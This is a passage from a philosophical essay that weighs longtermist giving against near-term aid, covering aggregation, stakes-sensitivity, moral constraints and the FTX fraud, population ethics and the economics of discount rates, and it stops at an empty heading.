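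Each way of judging claims has implications that are hard to accept. The *ex ante* view requires the donor to let 286 children die to cure one patient. Mogensen thinks nobody should take such a view seriously, because it would require us to save one dying person instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save billions of lives. The *ex post* view may require us to give everyone a pill that nobody has reason to want.

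The *ex post* view also appears to rule out ordinary disaster planning. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of 10 million people. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure one patient, Donald. Because the citizens' risks are linked, the view heavily discounts each citizen's claim, so it favours curing Donald over funding the project. Most people would consider a government negligent if it made that choice.

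Curran offers two replies. The first is to assess whole programmes of disaster prevention instead of single projects. A government that protects enough towns from enough hazards can expect to save somebody. It would take about 1,400 projects like the one at the volcano to have an even chance of preventing at least one disaster. The donor would need about 700 billion grants like hers for an even chance of preventing extinction, assuming each grant's chance of success was independent of the others. But Curran admits that a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives would still lose to Donald unless we allow some aggregation, and that a useless project could seem justified merely because it was part of a successful programme.

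Her second reply is that the chances of success are small for different reasons. We know how to make buildings survive earthquakes, and the only doubt is when an earthquake will come. Over a long enough period, we can expect the work to save lives. With many efforts to shape the far future, we don't know whether they would work at all, and waiting longer does not make success more likely. This reply is better, but it narrows her conclusion. Her objection would not apply to a proven method of deflecting asteroids, which would resemble the earthquake-proof building. It applies to the donor's grant only if the one-in-a-trillion figure reflects doubt about whether the grant does anything.

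Curran does not claim to have refuted longtermism. She still thinks we must save the man on the track and may attend to catastrophic risks, and she suspects that no moral theory can consistently allow both. Someone more confident about the volcano case than the train case could reasonably take her argument as a reason to accept aggregation, in which case the donor's original calculation would not change.

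### From "best" to "ought"

Curran can accept that, with enough passengers, it might be better for the train to arrive on time, and still deny that the bystander may let the man die. Greaves and MacAskill try to connect which outcome is better with how one should act through their stakes-sensitivity argument, which appeals to high stakes.

Mogensen's main counterexample is the transmitter room. Each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers, the total value at stake can be as large as we like. The rescuers should still free Jones. If so, high stakes alone do not create a duty to bring about the best outcome.

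An opponent could say that freeing Jones *is* the best outcome, because no amount of football outweighs his pain. Mogensen replies with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to spare a large group of people pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones. It would be better still to spare a larger group slightly milder pain than that, and so on, until the last group is spared only missing the end of a football match. If each step is an improvement, the last outcome is better than the first.

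The same chain does not show that we ought to leave Jones where he is. "Better than" carries over from step to step, but Mogensen argues that "ought to choose over" does not. He borrows a case about a runaway train from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm.

- We ought to divert the train so that it kills one person instead of five.
- We ought to let it kill the five rather than push that person into its path, where she would stop it and survive with terrible injuries.
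- But if the only choice is between diverting the train to kill her and pushing her, it isn't true that we ought to divert it, since surviving is better for her and worse for nobody.

Mogensen was responding to an early version of the stakes principle, which held that high stakes generally make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. The 2021 version excludes cases with serious side-constraints or large personal sacrifices. The transmitter room still seems to be a counterexample, because leaving Jones there violates no obvious constraint against harming, and freeing him requires little sacrifice from the rescuers. But future people could lose their lives rather than the hour of football that viewers would miss. The case therefore threatens longtermism only if a tiny chance of life is as trivial as an hour of football, and Curran tries to show that it is. Mogensen doubts that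 aggregation is the central issue and gives more weight to the non-identity problem.

Heikkinen agrees that longtermism conflicts with limits on aggregation at the stakes principle. A supporter of such limits can accept everything Greaves and MacAskill say about which outcomes are best and still reject that principle.

Charlotte Unruh rejects it for a different reason. She argues that beneficence is an imperfect duty, which requires us to help others often enough but leaves us free to choose whom and how. If so, the donor may buy the vitamins simply because she prefers to. Chappell responds in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* with a variation on Singer's pond. A man has his finger on a button that would send a robot to rescue a drowning person. He would lose nothing by pressing it, but he walks away because his chosen cause is music. Chappell finds this indecent. Some people might allow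 the man to press a second button that would support the arts instead, but Chappell thinks nobody should allow this if the first button would prevent a genocide.

Because the buttons are certain to work, they show only that stakes matter when we know what we will achieve. A one-in-a-trillion chance for each of 10¹⁷ people may not count as high stakes in the same sense, and Unruh could accept a duty in the genocide case without accepting one for the donor.

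Chappell also repeats his point that the donor can have most reason to choose the best option without having a duty to. Mogensen gives a reason for caution, drawing on Joshua Gert's idea that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. Saving a stranger at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. It does not follow that you must take the risk, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. The value of the far future might likewise permit the donor to pass over the 286 children without making it wrong to save them.

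### Harming people for the sake of the future

So far the donor has only had to choose whom to help. Suppose instead that she manages money other people gave for vitamins, and could secretly spend $1 million of it on preventing extinction. That would be stealing, which violates a serious side-constraint, so the 2021 stakes principle no longer applies. As Chappell points out, someone could accept that principle and also believe we must never violate a constraint, whatever the stakes.

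Most philosophers who believe in constraints are less strict, and think we may break a promise or even take a life if enough depends on it. Counting the far future creates a problem for this view. Suppose theft is permissible if it saves at least 1,000 lives. By expected value, the extinction option saves 100,000, so the donor may steal. On the larger estimates of future population, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh almost any constraint. To keep moderate constraints, longtermists must therefore say that we may violate someone's rights to prevent a harm only if the harm is reasonably likely, however large it is in expectation. David Wiggins offers a stricter solution. He holds that beneficence gives us no reason at all to do good by violating a prior duty.

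Constraints also create a problem for people who accept them. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen point out that even a drive to the shops changes the timing of other people's lives, and so changes who is born and who dies for generations. This will harm some people and benefit others. If causing harm is harder to justify than failing to help, the benefits may not make up for the harms, and we should do as little as possible. Defenders can reply that constraints forbid only harms we intend or can foresee for particular people. That would permit the drive but still forbid the theft, whose victims the donor could identify.

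### Integrity and demandingness

Bernard Williams objected in 1973 that utilitarianism can undermine the integrity of the person who acts on it. He described George, an unemployed chemist who is deeply opposed to chemical and biological weapons. George can have a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. A utilitarian would probably tell him to accept. Williams argued that this treats George's conviction as one more preference to weigh against everyone else's, when it is the basis on which George acts. If he must abandon it whenever the calculation favors doing so, he loses his integrity, in the sense that his actions no longer come from his beliefs.

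If the donor has spent 20 years working to prevent blindness in children, she has an agent-relative reason, one that depends on who is acting, to keep funding the vitamins. Williams would think it unreasonable to expect her to drop that work because someone had raised an estimate of future population from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. Her commitment might make her choice permissible when the case for switching rests on a guess. It does not show that the vitamins do more good, and it would not excuse her if switching were certain to save many more children.

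The demandingness objection concerns how much morality requires people to give up. Naegeli notes in *Two Ways of Limiting Moral Demands* that if we must always maximise happiness, we may have to give up our most important goals, or even our lives. *Care and demandingness* includes the suggestion that various non-consequentialist views, not only utilitarianism, have similar implications.

Elizabeth Ashford replied to Williams that morality is so demanding because we live in a constant emergency, in which people in extreme poverty need help that richer people can give. Peter Railton similarly attributed these demands to unequal wealth and repressive governments. In a fairer world, utilitarians could mostly get on with their own lives.

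Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that this reply fails once we count future generations. He uses a simple economic model in which every member of a generation is equally rich. Because savings grow and benefit everyone who comes later, each generation does the most good by saving nearly all its income. The model contains no emergency, only a long future and productive investment. Another popular way to reduce moral demands is to limit people to their fair share of a collective effort. Mogensen adds that this does not help, because everyone in the model already contributes and the demand is still extreme.

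Samuel Scheffler's solution is to let people give their own interests extra weight. In Mogensen's simplified version, an agent has to choose an option only if it maximises

own welfare + (1/*k*) × the total welfare of everyone else,

where *k* is a number greater than 1. If *k* is 100, she may refuse to give up her life to save fewer than 100 strangers. For the donor to be allowed to refuse to die for her one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk, *k* would have to be more than 100,000.

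Mogensen thinks the size of the future makes any such number absurd. He uses estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave a 1 per cent chance to a future with space settlement and digital minds. On those figures, cutting extinction risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. If nobody has to die for so small a reduction, *k* must be more than 10²⁰. But then nobody would have to accept even a one-in-10-billion risk of death to save 10 billion people for certain.

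However, the absurdity depends on the larger estimates. With a *k* of 100,000, the donor could refuse to take more than a one-in-100,000 risk of death to save a stranger. That is selfish, but many people might allow it. The objection also doesn't help with her actual choice, which is whom to give to, though it may limit how much she must give.

### The FTX fraud

Bankman-Fried was unusually open about maximising expected value. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play and keep playing, with some caveats about whether the second Earth would double the value. Ten rounds would raise the expected value by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything survived would be about one in 840. Cowen also asked him which implications of utilitarianism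 he could not accept, and he declined to name a limit.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, after prosecutors showed that he had taken billions of dollars of customers' deposits and used them through his trading firm, Alameda Research. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan rejected the defence's argument that customers had lost little because the bankruptcy process would repay them. Bankman-Fried had no right to gamble with their money, whatever the outcome.

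Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that framework. The jury had to decide whether he committed fraud, but did not have to decide whether this belief led him to it. His own account of his motives is also unreliable. Shortly after FTX collapsed, a Vox reporter asked him whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he replied that a lot of it had.

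Leading effective altruists had already rejected this kind of reasoning in print. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill limited their principle to cases without serious side-constraints. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it brings about the best outcome. Toby Ord, another founder of the movement, warned readers of *The Precipice* in 2020 not to let high stakes lead them to abandon their integrity.

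The principle that Greaves and MacAskill defended does not permit the fraud, so the fraud is not a counterexample to it. The fraud does not refute expected value reasoning either, because a person's willingness to take enormous risks with her own money does not determine whether she will steal. To count the case against either principle, a critic would have to show that people who accept it commit more fraud than similar people who do not, and one man's conviction cannot establish that.

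The case does count against the weaker assumption that written exceptions are enough to protect people from someone who thinks the stakes are very high. The movement had published its warnings, and one of its largest donors stole billions of dollars anyway. If Ellison's account is accurate, he knew the usual arguments for keeping such rules and did not accept them. Anyone who teaches that the far future is worth 10¹⁷ lives has reason to ask what students will do with that number when a constraint forbids what they want to do. Consequentialists have more reason than most, because the effects of teaching a principle are among the consequences they must count.

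## Deciding whether people who may never exist count

Nearly all of the 10¹⁷ people in the donor's calculation will exist only if humanity survives. About 8 billion people are alive today, and a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction saves 0.008 of them in expectation. The other 99,999.992 expected lives are those of people who do not exist yet. If the donor leaves them out, the vitamins do about 36,000 times as much good as the extinction option.

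Even 0.008 is a high estimate, because extinction could come late in this century. By then, many people now alive would already have died, and the rest would lose fewer years on average than a child who dies of malnutrition.

### Three ways to count new lives

Suppose one number measures how well a whole life goes. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. The total view adds up these numbers, so an extra happy person always makes the outcome better, however many people already exist. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) notes that this gives a very simple explanation of why extinction would be so bad. The deaths of everyone alive would be only a small part of the loss, because extinction would also prevent all future happy lives.

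The total view also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Compare two populations:

- 10 people with excellent lives: 10 × 100 = 1,000
- 2,000 people with lives barely worth living: 2,000 × 1 = 2,000

On the total view the second population is better, although everyone in the first has a far better life than anyone in the second. This holds however good the first population's lives are and however many people it contains, because a large enough second population always has more total wellbeing. Parfit imagined people who never suffer but have nothing to enjoy except "muzak and potatoes". A longtermist who accepts the total view should prefer a large enough future of such lives to a smaller future of excellent ones.

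Critical-level views avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 2, the first population scores 10 × 98 = 980 and the second scores 2,000 × (−1) = −2,000. But adding a person with a welfare of 1 makes the outcome worse, even if she is glad to be alive. Adding 100 such people lowers the score by 100, while adding one person in misery, at −20, lowers it by only 22. These views therefore imply that it would be better to add the miserable person, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

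A critical level makes little difference to the donor's choice unless it is very close to or above the welfare of an average future life. If it is a fifth of that welfare, the extinction option is worth 80,000 lives instead of 100,000. The vitamins would be the better option only if the critical level were more than 99.7 per cent of that welfare. If it is higher than the average, preventing extinction does harm.

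Animals also count on both views, but the donor's calculation leaves them out. Including them makes the value of human survival harder to judge. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrates have declined in number by 28 per cent on average over forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, choosing between many people and far more animals resembles the choice in the Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen argues that on a critical-level view, most wild animals probably fall below the critical level, so the world would be better without them. People also raise billions of chickens in conditions that may make their lives not worth living.

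On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. We therefore have reason to make people happier, but no reason to create new people just because they would be happy. This fits how most of us think about couples who decide not to have children, since we don't think they wrong the child they might have had. Schmidt and Barrett raise a similar question about extinction, asking whom we have treated unjustly if future people never exist.

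### The non-identity problem

Parfit's best-known challenge to person-affecting views comes from cases in which our choices determine who will exist. Mogensen gives the example of Hiroko, who has an infection that will cause any child she conceives now to be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear. We can assume, as most people do, that blindness makes a life go less well, though the life is still worth living.

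1. If Hiroko waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm.
2. So the blind child would never have existed if Hiroko had waited, and is not worse off because she didn't.
3. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
4. So it is not worse for Hiroko to conceive now.

Most people reject the conclusion and think it would be better to wait. Since the first two steps are hard to deny, these people have to give up the third, the central claim of a person-affecting view.

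The same reasoning applies to public policy. In Parfit's Depletion case, a community can use up certain resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. Within a few generations the policy will also have changed who is born, so the people living in those later centuries are no worse off because of it.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, uses a version of Depletion to defend longtermism. The numbers here are only an illustration.

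| Outcome | 10 present people | 1,000 future people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the present | 80 each | 40 each | 40,800 | 40.4 |
| Favour the future | 50 each | 80 each (different people) | 80,500 | 79.7 |

The second outcome has a higher total, a higher average and less inequality, so anyone who denies that it is better must think something else matters. Wilkinson presents this as the simplest of several such results, and suspects that denying longtermism has worse implications than accepting it. But a committed supporter of the person-affecting view will readily accept this result, because she already thinks it matters *who* gets the welfare. She can point out that the second outcome is worse for ten people and better for nobody.

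Others revise the person-affecting view. On what Greaves and MacAskill call a "wide" version, we pair each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare their welfare, even if they are different people. A wide view condemns Depletion but still gives no weight to merely adding happy people. On a "narrow" view, we cannot rank outcomes that contain different people, so Greaves and MacAskill consider such views implausible.

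One can also accept that waiting is better but deny that Hiroko has to wait. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly stay childless if her only alternative were to have a sighted child. Mogensen argues that anyone who thinks she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one needs to explain why. He adds that if she faced the same choice repeatedly, the total difference in welfare could become arbitrarily large, and each choice would still be permissible. If he is right, this is another case, like the transmitter room, in which high stakes create no duty.

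### The asymmetry

Most people who see no reason to create happy lives think we have a reason to avoid creating miserable ones. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. It seems at first to make extinction desirable. If 1 per cent of future lives are not worth living, the donor's grant would add an expected 1,000 miserable lives and 99,000 good ones, but under the asymmetry the good ones count for nothing. The philosopher Nils Holtug objected to the asymmetry on these grounds.

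Mogensen replies that this argument assumes a bad thing combined with a neutral thing is always bad overall, and that supporters of the asymmetry have good reason to reject that assumption. He imagines three outcomes.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The second outcome adds only lives worth living to the first, so by the asymmetry it is not worse. The third seems better than the second, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. So the third cannot be worse than the first, even though it contains a life not worth living. In the same way, a future with some miserable lives need not be worse than extinction.

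But a similar argument shows that neutral additions can cancel good things. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 while Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. It would be better if both had 5, but by the asymmetry even that is not better than Afryea living alone at 5. So her gain does not make the outcome better. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel both losses and gains.

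Greedy neutrality undermines the comparison between 0.008 lives and 286. That comparison ignores future people, and calling their existence neutral does not entitle the donor to ignore them. If adding good lives can cancel losses to people who already exist, it may cancel the deaths of the 286 children, in which case the extinction option would be neither better nor worse than the vitamins. Steele (2022) argued in a talk that neutrality offers "no easy escape" from longtermism, because enough good future lives could offset even an extreme decline in present lives, though they might not outweigh it. She advised critics to challenge the longtermists' empirical assumptions instead. Her chapter on the subject appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A student's reply, *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, quotes the chapter's premise that a life with positive welfare is neither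 better nor worse than no life.

The donor could avoid greedy neutrality by giving no weight to people who may never exist, but she would then have no reason to avoid creating someone whose life would be nothing but agony. Almost everyone accepts that we do have such a reason, which is one half of the asymmetry.

Risk raises another problem, because any child might have a wretched life. If that possibility counts against having her and the much likelier happy life counts for nothing, ordinary parents have a reason not to have children and no reason on the child's side to balance it. Thomas reviews such problems in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019) and offers principles for reducing choices under uncertainty to choices under certainty. Wilkinson cites later work by Thomas showing that several theories with the asymmetry still lead to longtermism.

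### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

A small example shows why it is hard to find a theory that condemns Depletion, includes the asymmetry and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| B | The same 10 at 101, and 990 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| C | The same 1,000 people as in B, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

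B seems at least as good as A, because the original ten are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same people, more welfare and perfect equality. So C is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion on a small scale.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several stronger results. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he showed that any welfare-based theory that meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counter-intuitive conclusions. In *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003), he proved that no theory can satisfy all five of the following conditions, simplified here.

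1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make the outcome worse.
3. A slight loss to one well-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to her new level.
4. Adding enough excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of lives barely worth living.
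5. A population of excellent lives is not always worse than some population that combines many terrible lives with a huge number barely worth living.

The total view violates the fifth condition, and a critical-level view violates the second because the newcomers may fall below the critical level. Since every rival also has a counter-intuitive implication, having one is not enough to refute the total view. This helps longtermists somewhat, but the theorem gives no reason to give up the fifth condition rather than the second.

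The theorem also assumes that we can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of small steps. Someone can deny this by treating some goods, such as love or understanding, as better than any amount of mild pleasure. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that adds up the higher goods first and uses the lower ones only to break ties. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because no number of lives with only muzak and potatoes could outweigh a life that contains higher goods. Thornley (2021) argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* that this response fails once we consider risk, because Arrhenius's results can be restated for choices with uncertain outcomes.

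Others dispute the conditions. The philosopher Simon Knutsson questions the fourth condition's assumption that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. In an online discussion of Thornley's paper, the economist Dean Spears said that philosophers should stop insisting that a satisfactory theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley agreed that a theory with that implication might still be satisfactory.

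### Which longtermist aims survive

Rejecting the total view removes the main reason for preventing extinction, but other longtermist aims do not depend on that view. One is preventing the permanent AI-controlled future that Greaves and MacAskill describe, whether the AI pursues its own goals or a dictator's. Such a future might contain a vast population, so preventing it would mainly affect how well people live rather than how many there are. Suppose the donor's $1 million could instead reduce by one in a trillion the probability that a permanent regime halves the welfare of 10¹⁷ future people. The table gives each option's value in lives saved or equivalent welfare.

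| Use of $1 million | Total view | Wide person-affecting view | Only people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 286 | 286 | 286 |
| Preventing extinction | 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Preventing the regime | 50,000 | 50,000 | At most 0.004 |

The wide view here gives no weight to extra lives and leaves out greedy neutrality. On that view, the donor should stop funding extinction prevention, but she still has a longtermist option 175 times as good as the vitamins. The asymmetry also supports preventing futures in which most people have lives not worth living. Greaves and MacAskill add that this aim would still apply even if human survival were bad on balance. All of this assumes that the donor can change the quality of the far future by as much as she can change the risk of extinction, which is harder to establish.

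Preventing extinction can also be worth paying for just to protect people alive now. To match the vitamins on that basis, $1 million would have to cut the risk by about one in 28 million. Greaves and MacAskill's rough estimate for AI safety implies a cut of one in 100 million, which would save 80 people now alive, at $12,500 each, if every such catastrophe killed everyone. Schmidt and Barrett report an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that most efforts to reduce extinction risk are competitive by rich countries' cost-benefit standards, even counting only present people. Rich countries will often spend millions of dollars to prevent one death, so $12,500 easily meets that standard. But the vitamins would still save more than three times as many people for the same money, so reducing extinction risk can be a good use of taxes even if it isn't the best use of a donor's money.

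Even on the total view, preventing extinction may not be the best option. Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all future generations. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, another chapter of the 2025 collection, accept the ethics behind this argument but dispute its assumptions that the population would fully recover from any smaller catastrophe and that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise the population in the long run. A permanent increase in natural resources might do so more cheaply. If the donor could raise the number of people Earth supports by one part in a trillion for the next billion years, she would add the same 100,000 lives without affecting the risk of extinction.

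Schmidt and Barrett think the case for what they call medium longtermism, which looks ahead a few thousand years, is less contested. Its aims include building institutions that represent future generations and helping governments learn from their mistakes. These would benefit people who are likely to exist whatever we do, although we cannot say who they will be. Many theories of justice also support such aims, but often require only that future people reach some minimum standard. Far fewer lives are also at stake over this period. At 10 billion lives a century, the next 3,000 years contain 300 billion lives, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all would save 0.3 lives in expectation. The donor would need a chance of about one in a billion to match the vitamins.

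## Setting a discount rate

The donor's figure of 100,000 lives gives future lives full weight, however late they come. Governments, by contrast, apply a social discount rate when they decide whether to build a hospital or a flood barrier. This rate marks down future consumption by a few per cent for each year of delay. At 3 per cent, a benefit worth $1 million a century from now counts as about $52,000 today. If the donor marked down lives at that rate, preventing extinction would be worth almost nothing to her. But governments discount for several reasons, and the least controversial one does not apply to lives.

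### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually calculate the discount rate using a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of national saving in 1928. We can derive the formula by asking how much society must get back next year to make it worth giving up one pound of consumption this year.

1. An extra pound brings less welfare to a richer person. Economists usually assume that the welfare it brings is proportional to 1/*c*^η, where *c* is the person's consumption and η (eta) sets how fast the benefit falls.
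2. If consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, a pound next year brings only 1/(1 + *g*)^η times as much welfare as a pound this year.
3. If society also counts next year's welfare for less merely because it comes later, we divide again by 1 + δ, where δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
4. So the trade breaks even when each pound given up returns (1 + δ)(1 + *g*)^η pounds. Call this amount 1 + *r*.
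5. When the rates are small, that product is very close to 1 + δ + η*g*, which gives the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η*g*

The social discount rate is the rate of pure time preference plus the product of the growth rate of consumption and a number for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

At 2 per cent growth, people become twice as rich in 35 years. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. At this growth rate, with no pure time preference (δ = 0), *r* is 2 per cent when η is 1 and 4 per cent when η is 2. A δ of 0.5 per cent would raise these rates to 2.5 and 4.5 per cent.

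η can also express concern about inequality between people alive now. An η of 1 means adding up the logarithms of people's consumption, whereas the rule that favoured the rural grant over the city one added up the logarithms of their welfare. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a report commissioned by the British Treasury, recommends a value of 1.25 for comparisons across time and between people. An extra pound then counts about 2.4 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income.

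Growth can also be negative. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, with η at 1.25 and δ at zero, *r* would be −1.25 per cent, and a pound next year would be worth more than a pound now.

### Why later benefits might count for less

People may argue for discounting the future for any of three reasons: later people may be richer than we are, they may not exist, or their welfare may matter less because it comes later. Only the third reason is pure time preference.

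| Reason | What loses weight | Usual place in the formula | Does it apply to a future life saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later people may be richer | Money and goods | η*g* | No |
| Later people may not exist | Any benefit that depends on their existence | A separate risk term, or part of δ | Yes, in proportion to the probability |
| Their welfare comes later | Welfare itself | δ | Yes, even if they are certain to exist |

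Economic growth gives us a reason to discount future money but not future lives, because being rich does not make it less bad to die young. Greene's *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* quotes a more general version of this point from the philosopher John Broome. Economists typically discount commodities, the things that people buy and sell, whereas philosophers typically think about well-being. One can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being. Much of the apparent conflict between economists and philosophers disappears once we ask whether a given rate applies to commodities or to well-being.

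The possibility that later people won't exist is harder to classify, because it grows with time and so looks like pure time preference in a formula. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, sets out when we may discount for it. An analyst comparing climate policies uses a simplified model that leaves out many possible events. Mintz-Woo allows her to discount for an omitted event provided that its probability doesn't depend on the policy and that, once it has happened, the choice of policy makes no further difference.

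An asteroid that kills everyone in 2080 meets both conditions, because the world afterwards is equally empty whether or not we cut emissions. A plague unrelated to the climate may not meet them, because the number of people it kills depends on the size of the population, which earlier climate policy may have changed.

This kind of discounting ranks policies the same way as an ordinary expected value calculation. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives to 2100. If it does, one policy brings benefits of 100 and another brings 80. Let *X* be the value of the outcome if humanity has died out.

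- First policy: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × *X*) = 90 + 0.1*X*
- Second policy: (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × *X*) = 72 + 0.1*X*

The first is better by 18 whatever *X* is, so the analyst can reduce both benefits by 10 per cent and ignore *X*. Mintz-Woo thinks this is the method's main advantage, because nobody agrees on how to value extinction.

For climate policy, Mintz-Woo tentatively assigns a 10 per cent probability to extinction by 2100 from causes other than climate change. He adds 1 per cent for humanity leaving Earth and 1 per cent for people living in some way that climate policy does not affect, such as under domes. He loosely converts these into yearly rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 per cent, which total 0.12 per cent. His range goes up to 0.42 per cent a year, which is meant to match an even chance of extinction by 2100. But a constant yearly risk of 0.42 per cent from 2019 would produce only about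 a 29 per cent chance by then, and an even chance would require about 0.85 per cent. The error does not affect his principle, but it shows how easy it is to overlook the large assumption behind a small yearly rate.

Mintz-Woo uses the symbol δ for this figure and acknowledges that he is discounting for something that only correlates with time. It is not pure time preference in the sense used here, because it gives full weight to anyone who is certain to exist and certain to be affected by our policies.

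Several philosophers object even to this. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that it is a mistake to discount for time rather than probability, and Broome would prefer analysts to list the possible scenarios and weight each by its probability. Mintz-Woo replies that the results are the same and that a single rate is easier to use. If so, they disagree only about presentation, and Broome's method has the advantage that nobody could mistake it for a judgement about whose lives matter. Simon Caney holds the more radical view that it makes no difference whether a harm from climate change is certain or has a probability of 85 per cent. That is hard to accept when money is short, because a barrier against a certain flood would have no priority over an equally expensive barrier against a flood that may never come.

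The donor cannot use Mintz-Woo's method for the extinction she is trying to prevent, because her grant is meant to change its probability. She can use it for later catastrophes that her grant does not affect, and a lasting risk of those would shrink her total considerably.

### The case for a zero rate

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that a person should care as much about how he will feel in a year as about how he will feel in a minute. John Rawls, who was not a utilitarian, agreed that being earlier or later is not in itself a rational ground for caring more or less about something. Greene calls people who hold this view time neutralists and illustrates it with a choice between one cookie now and two tomorrow. You might have a good reason to take the single cookie, such as doubting that tomorrow's will arrive or thinking that they may be stale. But if you take it even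 partly because it comes sooner, you are accepting what you yourself consider less pleasure for an arbitrary reason.

Sidgwick extended the view from a single life to everybody. He thought the date someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, though we may treat distant effects differently because we are less certain of them. Whoever waits for the second cookie also gets to eat it, but when one generation saves for another, the people who benefit are not the ones who make the sacrifice. Prudence cannot justify that sacrifice, so Sidgwick needs the extra premise that we should be impartial between people. Someone who thinks we may favour those close to us can accept his view of a single life but reject his view of generations.

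In the 1928 paper that introduced the Ramsey rule, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. He assumed that the consequences of saving are known for certain, so his objection doesn't apply to discounting because the future is uncertain. It also doesn't apply to the rule's growth term, which his own theory needs.

Parfit saw no more reason to think an injury matters less because it happens 500 years away than because it happens 5,000 miles away. With Cowen, he asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Almost anyone would think she had no right to make that trade, but even a low discount rate, compounded over 2,000 years, would make the death count for less than the dessert.

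The effect comes from compounding. At 1 per cent a year, the weight of a life is divided by 1.01 each year, and so by just over a million after 1,390 years. One life now therefore outweighs a million lives about 1,390 years from now. At that rate, someone in the year 636 should have let a million people die in 2026 to save one neighbour. A lower rate only postpones this result, to about 13,800 years at 0.1 per cent.

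Broome also argues that discounting makes the badness of a war depend on when the person judging it lives, which he finds absurd. People living shortly before Julius Caesar's wars who discounted at 1 per cent a year would have to count one death in those wars as equal to about 400 million deaths in the Second World War, and so judge Caesar's wars to be incomparably worse. We judge the opposite, and they could even know that we would and that the only difference between us is when we live.

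Mintz-Woo replies that our position differs from that of Caesar's contemporaries in certainty as well as date. The World Wars are facts for us but were at most a risk for them, and it is reasonable to discount a risk. This is a good defence of discounting for probability, but it doesn't support pure time preference. If a reliable oracle had told the Romans exactly how many people would die in the twentieth century, Mintz-Woo's reason for discounting those deaths would no longer apply, and only someone with a positive rate of pure time preference would still discount them.

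These arguments are strongest against a constant yearly rate, which eventually reduces the weight of any number of people to almost nothing. They are weaker against a rule that gives extra weight to one's own generation and perhaps the next two, then counts everyone later equally. That rule never implies that a million later lives matter less than one present life, unless the extra weight is itself more than a million to one. But standard formulas use a constant rate, δ, and people who try to avoid longtermism by discounting usually do too.

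### Recalculating the long shot

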